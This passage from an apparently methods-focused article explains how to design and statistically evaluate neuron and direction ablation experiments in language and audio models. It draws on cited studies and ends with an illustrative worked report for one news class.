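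For each set, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of units in each layer as the original. Matching by layer matters because the damage depends on depth, as it did in GPT-2. If the random units came from other layers, the comparison would reflect differences between layers instead of the value of the ranking.

If the chosen set has effect x, and K random sets have effects with mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

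t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/K))

The denominator is the typical distance between one new random set and the average of the K sets already drawn. A chosen set passed only if it stood out on both the mean probability of "impaired" and the log-odds (the "impaired" logit minus the "healthy" logit).

Seven of the 24 sets passed, all in three of the five models. In Kimi-Audio, one of those three, zeroing a set chosen for healthy speakers changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers the model had classified correctly. Zeroing random sets of 2,652 units from the same layers did so for 16% on average. The same control applies to gains in accuracy. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, zeroing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz raised accuracy on country and pop, while zeroing 26 random neurons changed nothing.

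Random sets don't control for how active the units are. The chosen units may be unusually active, and zeroing an active unit removes more than zeroing a less active one. For the eight chosen sets with the largest effects, Zhao and colleagues therefore drew 20 further control sets that also matched the chosen units in how often and how strongly they were active. These controls were a harder test because their effects varied more. The Kimi-Audio set raised the log-odds of "impaired" by 1.60, while its activity-matched controls averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.60 (t is about 2.5). Six of the eight sets passed. For one of the two that failed, most of the matched controls moved the decision further than the chosen set did, and in the opposite direction.

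Some rankings leave no equally active neurons outside the ablated set to use as a control. Haider and colleagues, for example, zeroed the neurons with the largest average absolute values. Their experiments need a different comparison, such as ablating neurons chosen for another class.

Classes can also differ in incidental ways. The impaired speakers paused more and spoke more slowly, so neurons chosen for impairment might just respond to speech rate. To check this, Zhao and colleagues ablated other sets of neurons chosen for properties such as speech rate and recording length. In Kimi-Audio, ablating these sets reproduced less than half of the original effect or pushed the decision the other way. The effects were stronger in the other two models, so the evidence for neurons specific to impairment is weaker there. A news experiment could run the same check with neurons chosen for article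 length or the number of numerals.

### Lost information or a moved threshold

The Kimi-Audio set passed both controls, yet the model still separated healthy speakers from impaired ones almost as well as before. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher "impaired" score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the score threshold for answering "impaired". The ablation that changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers lowered the AUC by only 0.059. For two of the four strongest sets, the AUC changed by 0.001 or less.

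The ablation mostly shifted every recording's log-odds in the same direction. For the four strongest sets, adding one constant to all of them accounts for 61% to 91% of the mean squared change. After the researchers subtracted the average shift, 90% to 97% of the decisions matched the unaltered model's.

Ablating random sets of neurons can't reveal a shift in the decision threshold, because most random sets barely move it. The experimenter has to measure the shift directly. With four classes, this means scoring every article by its Sports logit minus the highest other logit, then computing the AUC, which measures how well this score separates Sports from the rest, before and after the ablation. If recall on Sports falls sharply while the AUC barely changes, the neurons made the classifier more likely to answer "Sports", but it can distinguish Sports articles from the others about as well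 without them.

### Ablating another domain's neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, uses neurons that matter to something else as the control. Its 46 tasks fall into four domains, and its six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, the experimenters found the 0.1% of MLP units with the highest estimated influence, then altered those units while the model did a different task. They replaced the units' values with values from a version of the problem with a different answer. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

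| Domain | Its own neurons, its own tasks | Its own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Ablating a domain's neurons and measuring performance on other tasks shows whether those neurons are important to every task. A second control ablates other domains' neurons to see whether the domain is fragile to ablation in general. Social reasoning does worst on this control, because ablating other domains' neurons lowers its performance almost half as much as ablating its own.

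Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 between domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, which give it 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain loss to about 19 points and leaves the between-domain loss almost unchanged.

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the experimenters ran a permutation test, shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recomputing the gap each time. The real gap was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones (p < 0.0001), which would be unlikely if the domains made no difference. In separate tests, the gap was also significant for formal reasoning, language and physical reasoning, but not for social reasoning (p = 0.074 and 0.146 in the two checks).

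A permutation test needs enough classes to produce a small p-value. AG-News has only four, which can be paired with four sets of neurons in 24 ways, so even a perfect result could not give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04.

The share of neurons altered also affects the comparison. When the top 0.05% were altered, Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 on other domains' tasks, a ratio of about 13. At 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6, a ratio of 2.6. Measured by the ratio, the effect was much less specific at 5%, but the difference between the two losses grew from 13.8 points to 26.4. Reporting both losses avoids having to choose between the ratio and the difference. The replacement value matters too. When activations were replaced with zeros at the 0.1% share, the same model lost only 1.5 to 8.5 points within a domain.

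A random control can't take the place of this comparison, as Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show. They studied circuits, the sets of internal parts on which a behaviour depends, for six tasks in five models. They zeroed each task's circuit and computed a **specificity gap**:

gap = (accuracy lost on task A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

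When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing one hurt most tasks more than removing a random set with the same number and types of parts. But the average gap was only 0.7 points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. The circuits were important to every task to about the same degree. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks.

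When the parts were single MLP units, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. The exception was the task with Mary and John, where zeroing the task's own units did not change accuracy. The units that mattered also varied from text to text, and those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the units that mattered in a typical example. An average ranking for a class may therefore pick neurons specific to that class but miss most of what the model uses on any one article.

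### Matching the size of the change

Two studies of sentiment removed directions instead of neurons and reached very different estimates of the damage. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removing a single direction for pleasant versus unpleasant feeling from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 37.2 points, from 87.6% to 50.5%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested.

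The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the control is weak because it uses only three random directions per model. The paper's statement that the effect lies 196 standard deviations from chance therefore relies on a standard deviation estimated from three numbers. The random directions also had the same length as the chosen one, but this does not equalise how much their removal deletes, which depends on how much of the hidden state lies along each direction. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the state's squared length, and a direction along which emotional texts differ strongly probably accounts for more.

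The accuracy of 50.5% also has two possible explanations. A separate classifier, fitted to the intact model's hidden states, predicted the labels. Ablation may have removed the sentiment information this classifier used, or it may have shifted the states so that the classifier gave nearly every sentence the same label. Accuracy on each class would distinguish between the two.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measured how much each removal took away. In the smaller of its two Qwen2.5 models, removing seven dimensions related to emotion changed 4.66% of the hidden state's squared length, which the paper calls its energy. Removing seven random dimensions changed 0.77%. The drop of 9.33 points on tweets, against 0.78 for random dimensions, was therefore not a fair comparison. The experimenters then scaled down the emotion removal on each text until it changed as much energy as the random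 removal did. These are the extra losses of accuracy beyond the random loss, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Dataset | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.39 (1.21 to 3.67) | 1.10 (0.22 to 2.05) |
| SST-2 | 0.66 (−0.10 to 1.49) | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.09) |

After correction for eight tests, the two effects on tweets remained significant, but the two on SST-2 did not. The experimenters treat even the tweet results as exploratory because they had already inspected the tweets in earlier analyses.

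Matching the energy by scaling down the ablation means removing only about 40% of the emotion component, because energy grows with the square of the change and has to fall from 4.66% to 0.77%. The 2.39 points therefore understate what full removal does beyond general damage. It would also be useful to scale up the control by removing about 42 random dimensions, which would carry 4.66% of the energy in this model's state of 896 numbers.

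The two papers' SST-2 results are hard to compare directly because one removed its direction at every layer and read the answer from a separate classifier, while the other intervened at one layer and used the model's own answer. Still, the share of energy removed is easy to report for neurons. It is the sum of the squares of the zeroed values divided by the sum of the squares of all the values. Reporting it would make Haider and colleagues' three rankings easier to compare.

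### Sampling error

A class with few test items can show a large drop by chance. If the true accuracy is p and the class has n items, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 items and 16 points with 10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 43% to 57% with 200 items and from 19% to 81% with 10. Li and Subramani tested on 200 items per task. The emotion classifier in *SYNAPSE* probably had about ten test items per class. One subset of Zhao and colleagues' data had five impaired speakers, so each speaker accounted for 20 points of accuracy on that class.

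The formula fails when the measured accuracy is 0% or 100%, because it gives a standard error of zero. If an ablated classifier labels none of 200 Sports articles correctly, its true accuracy on Sports articles could still be as high as about 1.5%.

**Paired tests.** The unaltered and ablated models classify the same articles, so the experimenter should compare them article by article. Let b be the number of articles that lose their correct label and c the number that gain it. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of

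√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose ablation lowers the number of Sports articles classified correctly from 180 to 160 out of 200, with 24 articles changing from right to wrong (losses) and 4 from wrong to right (gains). Accuracy drops by 10 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from 5 to 15. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from 3 to 17. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries.

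That result shows only that this ablation changed the answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a paired test to compare each of their random sets with the others on the same recordings, 75% to 95% of them came out significant. The models are deterministic, so any two ablations produce slightly different outputs, and a test over many items detects the difference. To claim that the chosen neurons are special, the experimenter has to treat the set of neurons as the unit of analysis and count how many random sets do as much damage.

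If a selected set of neurons is compared with K random sets, the smallest p-value that ranking can give is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.25 with three random sets, 0.048 with 20 and 0.01 with 99. Zhao and colleagues tested 24 selected sets against 20 random sets each, too few for any p-value from ranking to stay significant after correction for 24 tests. They therefore used the t statistic, which assumes that the random effects are normally distributed. They also found, without relying on that assumption, that nine of the 24 selected sets had a larger effect than all 20 of their random sets, compared with about one expected by chance.

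A confidence interval for the excess over random removal should reflect both the choice of articles and the choice of random sets. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses a bootstrap that resamples its 600 texts and 50 random removals with replacement, then recomputes the excess loss. After 50,000 repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the results.

The experimenter needs separate groups of articles for ranking neurons, for testing, and for choices such as the layer and the share of neurons. Related items should stay in the same group. Zhao and colleagues had 297 recordings from 156 people for choosing neurons, so they divided their data by speaker, not by recording. In a news dataset, two versions of one agency story belong in the same group. A harder test is to use a new dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested their four strongest sets of neurons on a second collection of recordings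 without choosing new neurons, and three still passed.

**Correction for many classes.** If ablation has no real effect on any of 14 classes, testing each at the 5% significance level gives a 51% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0036 for 14 classes. Holm's method, which *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

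Zhao and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests, and passes the results with the k smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30 for four classes, Holm's method passes one class and Benjamini–Hochberg passes three. Holm's method is better for a claim about a particular class because it limits the chance of even one false positive.

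### Checks of general ability

An ablation that ruins the whole model will lower performance on the target class along with everything else. The usual check for such damage in decoders is perplexity on ordinary text. When Haider and colleagues zeroed Llama's AG-News neurons, perplexity nearly doubled, a clear sign that the damage extended well beyond news topics.

A steady perplexity is less informative, because it averages prediction error over all tokens. If that error rises by 2 nats on 1% of tokens and stays the same on the rest, perplexity rises only from 7.00 to 7.14. Predicting ordinary text also doesn't test whether a model can still follow a classification prompt, an ability the ablation may have damaged. Checks can also give conflicting results. Llama's MMLU score hardly moved in the same experiment. Perplexity can't be measured for a fine-tuned BERT classifier, which outputs only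 class scores.

Asking a second question in the same format is closer to the control a classifier experiment needs. Zhao and colleagues kept the recordings and the lettered options but asked whether the speaker was male or female. Ablating six of the seven neuron sets they tested changed no decisions about gender. However, the models were far more confident about gender than about impairment, so ablation could have done some damage without changing a decision. Log-odds can show such damage, and for five of the seven sets they stayed within the range of random ablations. The researchers also ablated neurons chosen for gender and confirmed that this could move the gender decision.

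Reading the output also helps, because it can show differences between failures that an accuracy score would miss. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, altering language neurons produced grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact, while altering neurons for physical reasoning produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

### A worked report for one class

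Suppose an experimenter zeroes 40 neurons chosen for Sports in one layer of a news classifier, then tests the classifier on 200 articles per class. The control is 99 random sets of 40 neurons, matched to the Sports set in layer and activity. The numbers below are invented.

| Measurement | Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sports 95.0%, other classes 90.0% | The classifier recognised Sports well before the ablation. |
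| Target drop | Sports falls to 55.0% (82 articles lost, 2 gained) | Zeroing these neurons cost 40 points on the Sports articles tested. |
| Interval for the drop | 33 to 47 points | On similar new articles, the cost would probably lie in this range. |
| Matched random drop on Sports | 3 points on average, 9 at most | Sports depends on these neurons more than on equally active ones from the same layer. |
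| Drop on Sports from other classes' neurons | 6 points on average | Sports is not simply fragile when the classifier loses important neurons. |
| Collateral effect | 2.0 points on average (0.3 to 3.7); Business loses most, at 4.0 | The other classes depend on these neurons much less than Sports does. |
| AUC, Sports against the rest | 0.99 before, 0.80 after | The classifier lost some of its ability to tell Sports from other news, beyond any moved threshold. |

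None of the 99 random sets did as much damage as the chosen set, so the p-value is 0.01, which passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four classes. With 20 random sets, the same 40-point drop could not have passed on rank alone, because the lowest possible p-value would have been 1/21, or about 0.048.

A different result in one row would change the conclusion. If ablating the random sets had lowered the Sports score by 35 points on average, we could conclude little about the 40 neurons from the target drop. If the other classes had lost 30 points, Sports would still depend on the neurons, but they would not be specific to it. If the AUC had stayed at 0.99, we could conclude only that zeroing the neurons made the classifier less likely to answer "Sports".
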